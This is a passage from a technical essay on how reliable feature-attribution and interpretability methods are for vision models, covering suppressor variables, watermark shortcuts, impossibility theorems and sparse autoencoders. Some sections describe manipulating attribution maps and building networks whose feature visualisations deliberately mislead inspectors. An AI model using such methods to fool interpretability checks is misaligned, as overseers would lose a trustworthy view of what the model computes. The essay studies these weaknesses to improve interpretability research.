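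This correctly describes the model, since painting the wall darker and changing nothing else would raise the output by exactly the amount that x₂ fell. But it's wrong about the world, because dark walls are equally common behind both classes. Turning up the lamp would brighten the object and the wall together and leave the output unchanged. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that such examples make it unclear what people mean when they say that a model "uses" a feature.

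The opposed unit D = max(0, r − v) may be a plain redness detector for another reason: verticality could be a suppressor variable. If the previous layer overestimates redness whenever an edge is vertical, subtracting verticality corrects the error. The map then gives verticality the same negative attribution as it would if vertical edges were evidence against whatever D detects.

#### Which methods are affected?

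Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common methods do in a more general version of the example. The noise in the two inputs has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of *c*, and the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

With c = 0.8 and s₁ three times as large as s₂, the useless input gets 2.4 times the weight of the informative one, so keeping only the highest-ranked features doesn't solve the problem.

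If the noise is correlated, gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and the usual Shapley values all give x₂ a nonzero attribution. (The paper's formula for integrated gradients contains squared inputs, which can't be right for a linear model. The correct value, the weight times the input's distance from the baseline, is also nonzero.) Deletion tests don't reveal the problem, because the classifier does get worse without x₂, so a map that highlights x₂ scores higher.

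The methods that give x₂ zero compare the model's output with the data. The simplest, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 under the name *Pattern*, replaces the weight of each input with its covariance with the output:

$$a_j = \mathrm{Cov}\big(x_j, f(x)\big)$$

In the lighting example, the output is *z*. It varies with x₁ but not with x₂, so the wall gets zero.

Pattern has the opposite weakness. If a third input were an exact copy of *z* and the model gave it a weight of zero, Pattern would still give it a high score, because the copy varies with the output. That is useful for learning about the data but misleading to someone who wants to know what a unit computes.

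Haufe and colleagues want attribution methods to satisfy a formal condition called the statistical association property, under which a feature may get a nonzero attribution only if that feature alone is statistically related to the label. They argue that people already assume this when they use attribution maps to find flaws in a model or make scientific discoveries. The condition seems too strict when features interact. Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of redness and verticality, and each feature is present in half of the images, independently of the other. The label is then as likely to be on for red edges as for grey ones, and as likely for vertical edges as for horizontal ones. Under the condition, neither feature could get a nonzero attribution, although together they determine the label.

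#### A local version of Pattern

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends Pattern to non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, first approximates the model near one image with a linear model, for example with LIME. It then computes how each feature varies with the linear model's output, giving more weight to training images that resemble the image being explained.

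They demonstrate it on a version of exclusive-or with three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The label depends on whether the signals s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, and *d* is noise. The best classifier uses the sign of

$$(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$$

so x₃ is a suppressor. Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP (a way of estimating Shapley values) all gave it substantial attributions in a simulation, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

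Gjølbye and colleagues also give a proof that the attribution to x₃ is exactly zero, but it uses the covariances of the whole dataset. Weighting nearby examples more heavily changes those covariances. In a very small neighbourhood, the weighted inputs vary about equally in every direction, and PatternLocal returns roughly the original gradient, including the weight on x₃. The method therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to show how the noise is correlated but narrow enough for the linear approximation to hold. The researchers tuned such settings on images for which they knew the right answer, which users with real photographs can't do.

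#### Image benchmarks

An early benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that many popular methods performed poorly on linear problems. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built harder tasks in *XAI-TRIS*. They placed four-block shapes, like Tetris pieces, on noisy backgrounds of 64 by 64 pixels. In one task, a model must tell a T from an L when either can appear anywhere, in any of four rotations. In another, both shapes are always present, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign (both lighter or both darker than the background).

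Some backgrounds had independent noise in every pixel, and others had smoothed noise. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel beside the shape contains information about the noise on top of the shape. A model can use that background pixel to subtract the noise, which makes the pixel a suppressor.

The team tested 16 attribution methods on three kinds of model and measured, among other things, what share of the attribution fell on the shapes. Scores were usually lower with smoothed noise. For the shifted and rotated shapes on smoothed noise, nearly every method did worse than a Laplace filter, an edge detector that doesn't use the model.

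However, the comparison between backgrounds is flawed because Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes separately for each background until the models were accurate enough. For the shifted and rotated shapes, where the share dropped most clearly, the shape had a weight of 0.575 in the image with independent noise and 0.375 with smoothed noise. Fainter shapes may explain part of the drop. Only the task with two signed shapes used the same strength for both backgrounds.

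### Why do uninformative regions light up?

A region can also get attribution when it contains nothing for the model to subtract. Suppose an image has two halves, one with an informative pattern and one without, and the model doesn't know in advance which is which. The simplest solution applies the same weights **w** to both:

$$f = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{\text{top}} + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{\text{bottom}}$$

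The gradient is **w** in both halves, so a gradient map highlights the uninformative half just as strongly. The map correctly measures sensitivity, because the pattern would have affected the output in that half too. But it doesn't show where the evidence was in this image. Gradient times input removes the false highlight if the uninformative half is black, but not if it contains irrelevant texture.

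Shah and colleagues (2021) used images that joined an informative block to an uninformative one, and found that the gradients of standard models highlighted both blocks. They named this problem *feature leakage*.

#### Watermarks

In a well-known example, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on a classifier of horses and cars, and the attribution map highlighted a photographer's watermark that occurred mostly in one class. This seemed to prove that attribution maps can expose such shortcuts.

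Clark, Oliveira and colleagues added the missing control in *Feature salience* (2026). They trained convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each class had one, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 on data like their own to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes (guessing would give 0.5).

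The attribution maps hardly reflected this difference. With all five methods tested, pixels under the watermark got about twice the average attribution in all three groups. When the same photographs had no watermark, those pixels got about the average. Whether a test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method. Whether the network had learned the shortcut or had been trained on uninformative watermarks explained 2% to 3%. Networks trained without watermarks gave them the most attribution.

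The team then inverted the encoding of the images, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and retrained the networks. The images contained the same information, and accuracy was about the same. But for integrated gradients and one version of LRP, the watermark now mostly got less attribution than the same area without the watermark. The cause is probably the baseline problem from the section on gradients, since inverting the encoding makes zero stand for white instead of black.

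Attribution to the watermark could be accurate, because a network trained on images with uninformative watermarks may have to subtract them from the fur underneath. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values of the attributions, which would hide a difference in sign between the groups. Still, a highlighted watermark is poor evidence of a shortcut if a network without the shortcut gives nearly the same map. The direct test, which removed the link between watermark and class and measured accuracy, easily detected the shortcut.

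### Impossibility results

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for some questions about how a model behaves, someone relying on integrated gradients, Shapley values or similar attribution methods can do no better than guess at random. These methods are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the change in output, and linear, meaning that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. The theorems also require a moderately rich class of possible models, which neural networks easily provide.

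A case with one feature shows how this can happen. Take two possible models, a baseline of x = 0 and an input of x = 1:

$$f_1(x) = x, \qquad f_2(x) = \min(2x,\; 3-2x)$$

f₁ and f₂ both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But f₂ peaks at 1.5 when x = 0.75 and is falling at x = 1. A small increase in the feature therefore raises the output of f₁ and lowers the output of f₂. If both models are equally plausible, the attribution does not help predict which will happen.

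Running the model once more, at x = 1.1, distinguishes the two functions, because f₁ gives 1.1 and f₂ gives 0.8. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same approach in general, which is to define the question exactly and then evaluate the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. They apply their results to describing a model's behaviour near an input, finding spurious features, and advising someone what to change to get a different decision. The two-by-two experiment from the section on interactions also queries the model directly, with four evaluations.

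The theorem shows that attributions can fail when the range of possible models is wide enough, but they can still be useful. If we knew that the model was linear, for example, an attribution of 1 would mean that increasing the feature raises the output.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that this result is unsurprising, since nobody should expect a list of separate numbers to describe a very irregular function. It also makes the more pessimistic claim that such lists fail even for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features. The conjunctive unit C is consistent with this, since no pair of numbers could predict the effects of all three removals in the previous section. The paper proposes giving one attribution to a whole group of features. For C, a single score for redness and verticality together would be accurate, but someone would first have to discover that they form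 a group.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when equally accurate models rely on different correlated features, no ranking of those features can be complete, faithful to each model and the same for all of them. If red edges are always vertical in the training data, one network may learn to use redness and another verticality, with the same accuracy. A faithful ranking would put redness first for one network and verticality first for the other, so a ranking that stays the same must either misdescribe one of them or leave the two features unranked. A computer has checked a version of the proof, but this doesn't show how often real image classifiers disagree in this way.

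### Maps that change while the output does not

An attacker can also deliberately alter an image's attribution map. Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues did this with small changes to the image that left the classifier's output nearly the same. The redundant unit R = min(1, r + v) shows one way this can happen. At r = v = 0.495, its output is 0.99 and its gradient is (1, 1). If both values rise to 0.505, the output rises by only 0.01, to 1, but the gradient falls to (0, 0) and the gradient map goes blank.

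Integrated gradients from a grey horizontal baseline change only from (0.495, 0.495) to (0.5, 0.5), because the path covers both sides of the kink. Replacing the ReLUs with a smooth approximation, as integrated Hessians do, would also make the gradient change more gradually. Neither approach guarantees stable attributions in a deep network. An attacker can look for a perturbation that alters the gradients along the whole path, and completeness fixes only the total attribution, so its division among the pixels can still change.

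Someone who controls the model has more freedom to manipulate its explanations. They can add the same function to every logit, which changes every logit's gradient but leaves the probabilities unchanged (see the section on adversarial perturbations). Haufe and colleagues also point out that, more simply, a company that has to justify a decision could run several attribution methods, which often disagree, and present the most convenient map.

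#### Do redundant pathways make maps unstable?

Maps can also be unstable without an attacker. *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness* (Buono, Sheikholharam Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that networks contain several pathways that can produce the same output, so when a perturbation disrupts one pathway, another takes over and the explanation changes even though the output does not.

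Suppose the "dog" score is the larger of two numbers, 1.00 from a pathway that detects snouts and 0.99 from one that detects ears. The gradient passes only through the snout pathway, so a gradient map highlights the snout. If a tiny perturbation raises the ear pathway to 1.01, the map highlights the ears instead, even though the score rises by only 0.01. Covering the snout in the original image would lower the score by only 0.01, so an occlusion map would show the snout as unimportant.

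If this is right, an unstable map could be a sign of a robust model. Buono and colleagues propose Relative Attention Shift, a measure meant to capture how much the internal computation changes while the output stays constant. They announce a theorem and experiments, but their short workshop paper includes no proof or measurements, so the proposal is still a hypothesis. They attribute the redundancy to polysemanticity and superposition. The snout and ear pathways involve neither, so an unstable map alone wouldn't be evidence of superposition.

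### Feature visualisations that show the wrong thing

A *feature visualisation* shows what a unit responds to in general, rather than explaining one image. Researchers make one by starting from noise and optimising the image until it strongly excites the unit. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks in which these images are unrelated to what the units normally do.

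Their first method starts with two existing units in InceptionV1. F responds to feathers and D to doughnuts (this D isn't the opposed unit of the earlier examples). They add a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for natural photographs and 0 for the artificial images that occur during optimisation. A new unit then combines them, with *k* standing for a very large number:

$$\text{new unit} = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big)$$

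For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and the unit responds to feathers. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so the second term is zero and the optimised picture shows a doughnut. The team replaced every unit in the last layer this way, giving each the visualisation of another class. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their second method needs no classifier. Optimised images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so the method adds filters that stay at zero until the activation exceeds anything seen on natural images. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made the visualisations of all 512 units almost identical without changing the accuracy.

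Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of fraud may rarely be plausible, since it requires control over the model. More worryingly, they report that even ordinary networks process visualisations and photographs through largely different units. If a visualisation of a "cat" unit shows which features the network uses to detect cats, it should activate roughly the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do. They also prove that visualisations are guaranteed to be reliable only if we already know a lot about the network.

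This is a good reason to start from a photograph, as feature accentuation does, and to check any interpretation on natural images. The evidence for curve detectors in InceptionV1 is stronger than a visualisation alone would provide, because researchers also tested them with synthetic curves.

### Where, but not what

An attribution map may highlight the right part of an image without showing why the model made its prediction. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep. The network learned to rely on the square and often classified sheep without one as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. The missing square caused the mistake, but Grad-CAM couldn't highlight it because it wasn't in the image.

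Bacha and George therefore make maps of the training images. They first measure how similarly a training image and the test image would change the model's parameters θ, using the gradients of the loss L:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(\text{training image}),\; \nabla_\theta L(\text{test image})\big)$$

They then compute the gradient of S with respect to the pixels of the training image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square.

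To check the method on other photographs, they trained a network for one more step on a training image, keeping only the top 10% of its pixels. The loss on the test image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for a random 10%, so the maps find pixels that matter for training. But they are still gradient maps, so feature leakage could affect them too.

#### Colour and orientation in the same pixels

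When two properties belong to the same object, an attribution map may not be able to separate them even in principle. A red vertical edge is red and vertical in the same pixels, so a heatmap highlights the edge whether the unit it explains responds only to redness or only to verticality. The usual methods of enlarging a coarse map can also add errors by spreading attribution to places that had none, as Buono and colleagues illustrate.

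Attributions can mislead even when they keep the red, green and blue values separate. Suppose a unit detects vertical edges and gives all three colours equal weight. If the edge is pure red on black, the green and blue values are zero, so gradient times input assigns all the attribution to the red channel. The unit looks like a red detector although it ignores hue.

The plain gradient would show equal weights for the three colours here. For a simple unit in an early layer, the gradient's positive and negative values may form visible stripes at the unit's preferred angle. Taking absolute values or averaging over a coarse grid destroys that pattern.

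Another idea is to encode each pixel by more meaningful properties, such as hue, lightness and saturation, so that an attribution method can score each property separately. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues, who also ran the watermark experiment, trained networks on images encoded this way to distinguish animals from vehicles. In one version of the data, they darkened half of the animal images and lightened half of the vehicle images. Networks trained on this version relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer depended on the class.

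Four of the five attribution methods gave lightness a larger share of the attribution in bright images and a smaller share in dark ones, whether or not the network had learned to rely on it. The fifth, an older gradient-like method called deconvolution, gave lightness a slightly higher share in both darkened and lightened images. It did so only for the networks that had learned to use lightness as a shortcut, which is what we would want.

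So separate numbers for each property are not enough if the method mostly reproduces the size of those numbers. Orientation is even harder to handle than hue because it is a relation between neighbouring pixels, so no recoding of individual pixels can give it its own attribution. To separate the two properties in a trained network, we would have to find directions for them in some layer and then attribute the output to those directions instead of to pixels.

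## Does separating the features first make the explanation more reliable?

A heatmap can't separate redness from verticality when both belong to the same pixels. But a layer inside the network may store them in different directions, and researchers can use those directions in three steps. They rewrite the layer's activations as a sum of features, attribute the output to each feature, and then locate each feature in the image. Let **h** be the layer's activation vector, and let feature *k* have direction **d**ₖ and strength zₖ. The first two steps are

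$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_k z_k\,\mathbf{d}_k, \qquad S_k = z_k\,\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} f\cdot\mathbf{d}_k\big)$$

where **b** is a constant and Sₖ is gradient times input with features in place of pixels.

On a red vertical edge, a unit that responds only to redness has attributions of (1, 0) to redness and verticality, and a unit that responds only to verticality has (0, 1). These attributions show what each unit responds to, and the third step shows where.

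Separating the features first can identify which ones matter, but finding out how they combine still takes several altered inputs. The artificial units take redness and verticality as inputs, so their features are already perfectly separate. Integrated gradients still gave the averaging unit A, the conjunctive unit C and the redundant unit R the same attributions, and missed the suppression in the opposed unit D.

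### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns the directions from a layer's activations, without labels. An encoder computes the strengths **z**, and a decoder multiplies each strength by its direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction **ĥ**. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, use the standard form, which trains both parts to minimise

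$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_k z_k, \qquad z_k \ge 0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero so that each input activates only a few features. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers. Earlier researchers had tested InceptionV1's curve units with synthetic curves and found no dedicated unit for some orientations. Gorton repeated the test on the autoencoders' features. Some closely matched the known units, and others responded to the missing orientations, so the network represented those curves but spread them over several units.

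The method also separated a second-layer unit, which Olah and colleagues had been unable to categorise, into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. This is close to the problem of colour and orientation in the same pixels. But Gorton presents chosen examples and doesn't claim to have shown a general pattern. The paper gives no purity score and doesn't measure how well InceptionV1 classifies images when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

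### Finding where a feature comes from

Researchers usually interpret a learned feature by looking at where it is most active. In a vision transformer, many early features are active on only a few patches, so *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) displays those patches instead of whole images. By the later layers, attention has moved information between patches, so a feature can be most active far from the part of the image that activates it.

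Han and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of a CLIP vision transformer and attributed each feature's strength to the image patches. One feature, which they named "despair", was most active on an empty stretch of floor, but the attribution map highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They inspected the first 100 features in each layer by eye and found that such mismatches were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14% in layer 22.

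They also ran an insertion test, which tracked the feature's activation instead of a class score. The activation recovered faster when they ranked patches by attribution rather than by activation. Kim and colleagues report the same advantage in their later version of the method.

The "despair" feature supposedly needs both the pills and a frowning face, which would make it a conjunction like unit C. An attribution map can't establish this, so one would have to remove the pills, then the face, then both.

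#### Two features on the same patch

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, address features that are active in the same place but represent different properties, such as the presence of a pattern and its density. They multiply one feature's strength by γ and change the patch's activations by exactly that amount:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (\gamma-1)\,z_k\,\mathbf{d}_k$$

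A separate network then decodes the edited activations into an image. If the stripes on a bird become denser as γ rises, the feature probably represents density. The formula edits the original activations rather than the autoencoder's reconstruction, so reconstruction errors don't affect the image.

To test these pictures, Gu and colleagues asked a language model that accepts images to predict which of two photographs would activate a feature more strongly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. For DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, the results were:

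| Evidence shown | Birds (NABirds) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| most activating images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| the same, plus edited images | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| most and least activating images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| the same, plus edited images | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The edited images helped slightly on birds and hurt on ImageNet. Showing images with low activation helped more and doesn't require a decoder. The decoder could also introduce errors. If red edges in its training data were nearly always vertical, an edit meant to increase only redness might also produce a vertical edge.

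### Splitting units by what drives them

Another approach keeps the original units but splits each one according to its inputs. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) assume that a polysemantic unit responds to each of its properties through different units in earlier layers. For the 100 images that excite a unit most, they use gradient times input to measure how much each unit in the preceding layer contributed. They then cluster the images by these contributions. Each cluster becomes a "virtual" unit, and a new image belongs to the virtual unit whose average contributions are closest to its own.

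For example, one unit in a ResNet-50 separated into a virtual unit for printed letters and another for orcas. The team measured purity by the distance between CLIP embeddings of the image regions that activated a unit. In ResNets of three sizes, their clusters were purer than clusters based on the activations of the unit's own layer. Clustering made the images at least somewhat more alike for most of the 2,048 units they examined in ResNet-50, but much more alike for only a few hundred. The network doesn't change, so its outputs stay the same.

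The purity score can be wrong about whether images share a feature. One unit seemed to detect triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP placed the windmills and dogs far apart.

Of the artificial units, PURE would probably split R, because red horizontal edges and grey vertical edges excite it through different inputs. PURE would leave C whole, since only red vertical edges excite C strongly. It would miss the suppression in D, because the images that excite D most are red horizontal edges, where verticality is zero and so contributes nothing.

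#### Splitting inside the network

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, build the split into the network, so that researchers can study the new channels with ordinary tools. Their main example is a channel in a ResNet-50 that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. They make two copies of the channel and delete the inputs that mainly drive the cauliflower response from one and those that mainly drive the clock response from the other. Both copies still contain the remaining inputs, so a third channel computes that shared part and the network subtracts it once:

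$$\text{original} = \text{copy}_1 + \text{copy}_2 - \text{shared part}$$

The network's outputs therefore stay the same by design. The team applied the method to every channel in the last convolutional layer that met their definition of polysemantic. On images of the first concept, the first copy had on average 114% of the original channel's activation and the second had −9%. On images of the second concept, the copies had −21% and 125%. The shared part was close to 0% in both cases. (Under the formula above, the percentages should sum to 100, but they sum to 105 and 104. The way the team averaged activations may explain the difference.)

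This method needs class labels and handles two concepts at a time. The purity test also uses the same pairs of classes that determined which inputs to delete, though with different photographs.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels and applies the idea to DINOv2. It clusters the contributions to each unit, as PURE does, and divides the unit's incoming weights among several subunits. The subunits' weights always add up to the original weights, so their activations add up to the original activation.

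The parts can add up exactly even if the division isn't meaningful. As a control, Bağcı and colleagues divided the weights at random, which also preserved the sum but gave much less coherent subunits. An exact split can also hide a conjunction. Before its ReLU, C equals r + v − 1, which can be split into r − 0.5 and v − 0.5. These parts add up correctly, but neither represents the conjunction, because the ReLU creates it after the sum.

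### Purity, reconstruction and stability

Bağcı and colleagues compared their method with sparse autoencoders on the final layer of DINOv2. In the table below, coherence measures the similarity among the 100 images that most activate a feature. Variance kept is the share of variance in the activations that the reconstruction preserves, and accuracy is DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy when it uses the reconstruction. Agreement is the average cosine similarity between matching features from repeated runs. All values are percentages.

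| Method | Coherence | Variance kept | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original units | 36.2 | 100 | 84.3 | – |
| basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 47.8 | 77.6 | 13.3 |
| TopK | 47.6 | 88.6 | 82.2 | 81.2 |
| Matryoshka | 52.1 | 88.7 | 82.1 | 50.8 |
| Archetypal | 51.6 | 84.8 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Matching Pursuit | 56.9 | 90.3 | 82.9 | 78.1 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 100 | 84.3 | 91.7 |

Four newer kinds of sparse autoencoder (TopK, Matryoshka, Archetypal and Matching Pursuit) gave more coherent features than the original units but lost 10% to 15% of the variance and 1.4 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. Another kind, JumpReLU, kept 99.97% of the variance, but its features were less coherent than the original units.

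The lost part can matter to an explanation. If the reconstruction error is **e** = **h** − **ĥ**, a logit with weights **w** equals

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{b} + \sum_k z_k\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_k) + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}$$

To avoid misleading readers, an explanation has to list the error term along with the features. If a snout contributes +3 to the "dog" score, horns contribute −3 and the error contributes +1, the total is positive only because of the error, and nobody knows what the error represents.

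In the agreement column, two Matryoshka autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values had an average similarity of 51% between matched features. An explanation that names features from one may therefore have no close equivalent in the other. DUNE's 91.7% isn't quite comparable, because DUNE has no random starting values and the test only repeated its clustering on identical data.

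Coherence is also an imperfect measure of purity. Three vision-language models judged features from Semi-NMF, a simpler method, to be more coherent than DUNE's, although Semi-NMF kept only 57% of the variance. More worryingly, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), cited by Shi and colleagues, found that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

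### How a dictionary can hide or invent a conflict

The sparsity penalty can also join properties that the model stores separately. Suppose that a layer stores redness and verticality in two perpendicular directions of length one, and that each property is either fully present or absent. A dictionary with these two directions reconstructs a red vertical edge with strengths of 1 and 1, which add up to 2 in the penalty. If the dictionary also contains a direction of length one halfway between them, that direction alone can reconstruct the edge with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is smaller for the second. If red vertical edges are common enough, training can therefore produce a fused "red vertical" feature.

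This changes the explanation of unit D, which equals r − v before its ReLU:

| Dictionary | Active on a red vertical edge | Contributions to r − v |
|---|---|---|
| redness, verticality | both, at strength 1 | +1 and −1 |
| redness, verticality, fused feature | fused feature only, at strength 1.41 | 0 |

With the second dictionary, the conflict disappears from the explanation, which now looks the same as it would for a blank wall, even though neither the network nor the image has changed.

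The fused feature also makes the redness feature misleading. Like unit D, the redness feature is now active on red horizontal edges but not on red vertical ones. Someone who studied it would conclude that verticality suppresses redness, although the layer stores the two independently. Researchers call this failure *absorption*, because the more specific feature replaces the general one where both should be active.

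A dictionary can also break a real joint feature into parts. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to curves in two very different orientations, and Gorton found that it consisted mainly of a left-curve feature, a right-curve feature and a double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. The double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but it would also happen if the network had a real double-curve feature and the stronger penalty broke it up. A better test would use images with only the left curve, only the right curve, both curves and neither.

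Even when a feature isn't fused with another, the autoencoder may split it into several. For example, it might learn separate features for red cars, red birds and red fruit instead of one for redness. Shi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can still score well on the usual tests when this happens. But a researcher who switched off the red-car feature would learn little about how the model uses redness in general.

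Finally, a list of separate features leaves out the geometric relations between them, an objection Ivanov and colleagues raise against sparse dictionaries. Edge orientations, for instance, form a cycle, so the directions for neighbouring angles may overlap because the angles are similar, but the dictionary lists them as unrelated entries.

### Checking an attribution with an intervention

Researchers can remove a learned feature and leave the other features unchanged, which is a clear advantage over a pixel. Removing feature *k* changes the activations to **h** − zₖ**d**ₖ. If the attribution Sₖ is accurate, the output should fall by about Sₖ, or rise if Sₖ is negative. As in the faithfulness tests, removing single features reveals the suppression in D, but researchers have to remove both features together to detect the redundancy in R.

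Real networks may contain similar redundancy. Ivanov and colleagues cite a study of a language model by Prakash and colleagues (2025), in which making the model refuse required switching off 2,538 features. In that study, "backup" features became active when others were switched off. A feature that seems unimportant on its own may therefore have a substitute.

Bağcı and colleagues combined attribution and intervention on LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images in words. They asked it questions such as "Is there a cake in the image?" and used gradient times activation to find the subunits that favoured "yes" over "no". Then they suppressed these subunits and had the model write a new caption. Across 2,955 image-object pairs, they measured how often the object disappeared from the caption and how many other objects remained.

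At several removal rates, intervening on DUNE's subunits preserved more of the other objects than intervening on the original units or on sparse autoencoder features. Even so, the best setting scored only 38.9 out of 100 on the product of the removal and preservation rates, which would each be about 62% if they were equal. The score also counts some odd results as successes, such as one in which suppressing the "dog" subunits replaced the dog in the caption with a bird.

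### Do the scores predict the direction of an effect?

The most direct test of attributions to learned features was done on a language model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied how GPT-2 Small processes film reviews. They trained classifiers to detect positive reviews from the model's sparse autoencoder features and scored each feature with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Then they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured whether the model became more likely to continue with "wonderful" or with "awful".

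For 116 features and a linear classifier, the size of the SHAP scores correlated at 0.26 with the size of the interventions' effects. The correlation between the signed scores and the direction of the effects was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Different attribution methods agreed with one another much better than with the interventions, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right.

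An explanation of conflicting features must include the sign of each feature's effect, because support and suppression can have the same size. If an explanation of D gave verticality's effect the right size but the wrong sign, D would appear to add redness and verticality together.

The result on direction is less damaging to SHAP than it seems, though. With a linear classifier, the average score of feature *j* is

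$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where wⱼ is the classifier's weight, x̄ⱼ is the feature's average strength in 2,000 test sentences, and μⱼ is its average strength in 100 reference sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection of reviews, so the difference between the averages, and therefore the sign of the score, is mostly chance. A feature with a weight of 1 that is fully active in half of the sentences scores about +0.5 in those sentences and −0.5 in the others, which averages to zero. The weights themselves don't have this problem, and they had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

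Scores for individual sentences are a fairer test, but they still correlated only weakly with the direction of the effects. Among the features active in a sentence, the correlation was 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for a small neural network. This may be partly because SHAP explained the classifiers, while the interventions measured changes in GPT-2's output.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited the sentences. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment, the scores distinguished the changed features from the others with an AUROC of 0.79, but the AUROC was only 0.52, close to guessing, when they deleted the word that expressed the sentiment. A suppressor missing from a photograph causes a similar difficulty.

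### Is there similar evidence for vision models?

The vision experiments test parts of the strategy. Han and colleagues showed that attribution finds the patches that activate a feature, but they measured the feature's strength rather than the model's final output. Bağcı and colleagues measured the final output, but compared their subunits with other internal features, not with heatmaps. Gu and colleagues used gradients to find the patch features that support a feature of the whole image. Changing the patches along those features' directions gave more stable results than following the full gradient, but this comparison, too, was between two ways of changing activations.

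None of these experiments compares feature attributions with an ordinary class heatmap on the same intervention. Editing the image would give a fairer comparison than editing activations, because a heatmap doesn't predict the effects of activation edits. One could recolour an edge in one copy of a photograph, rotate it in another, and measure how much the class score changes each time. A heatmap assigns the edge a single importance, so only the attributions to redness and verticality can predict different effects for the two edits. The experiment would show whether those predictions are right.
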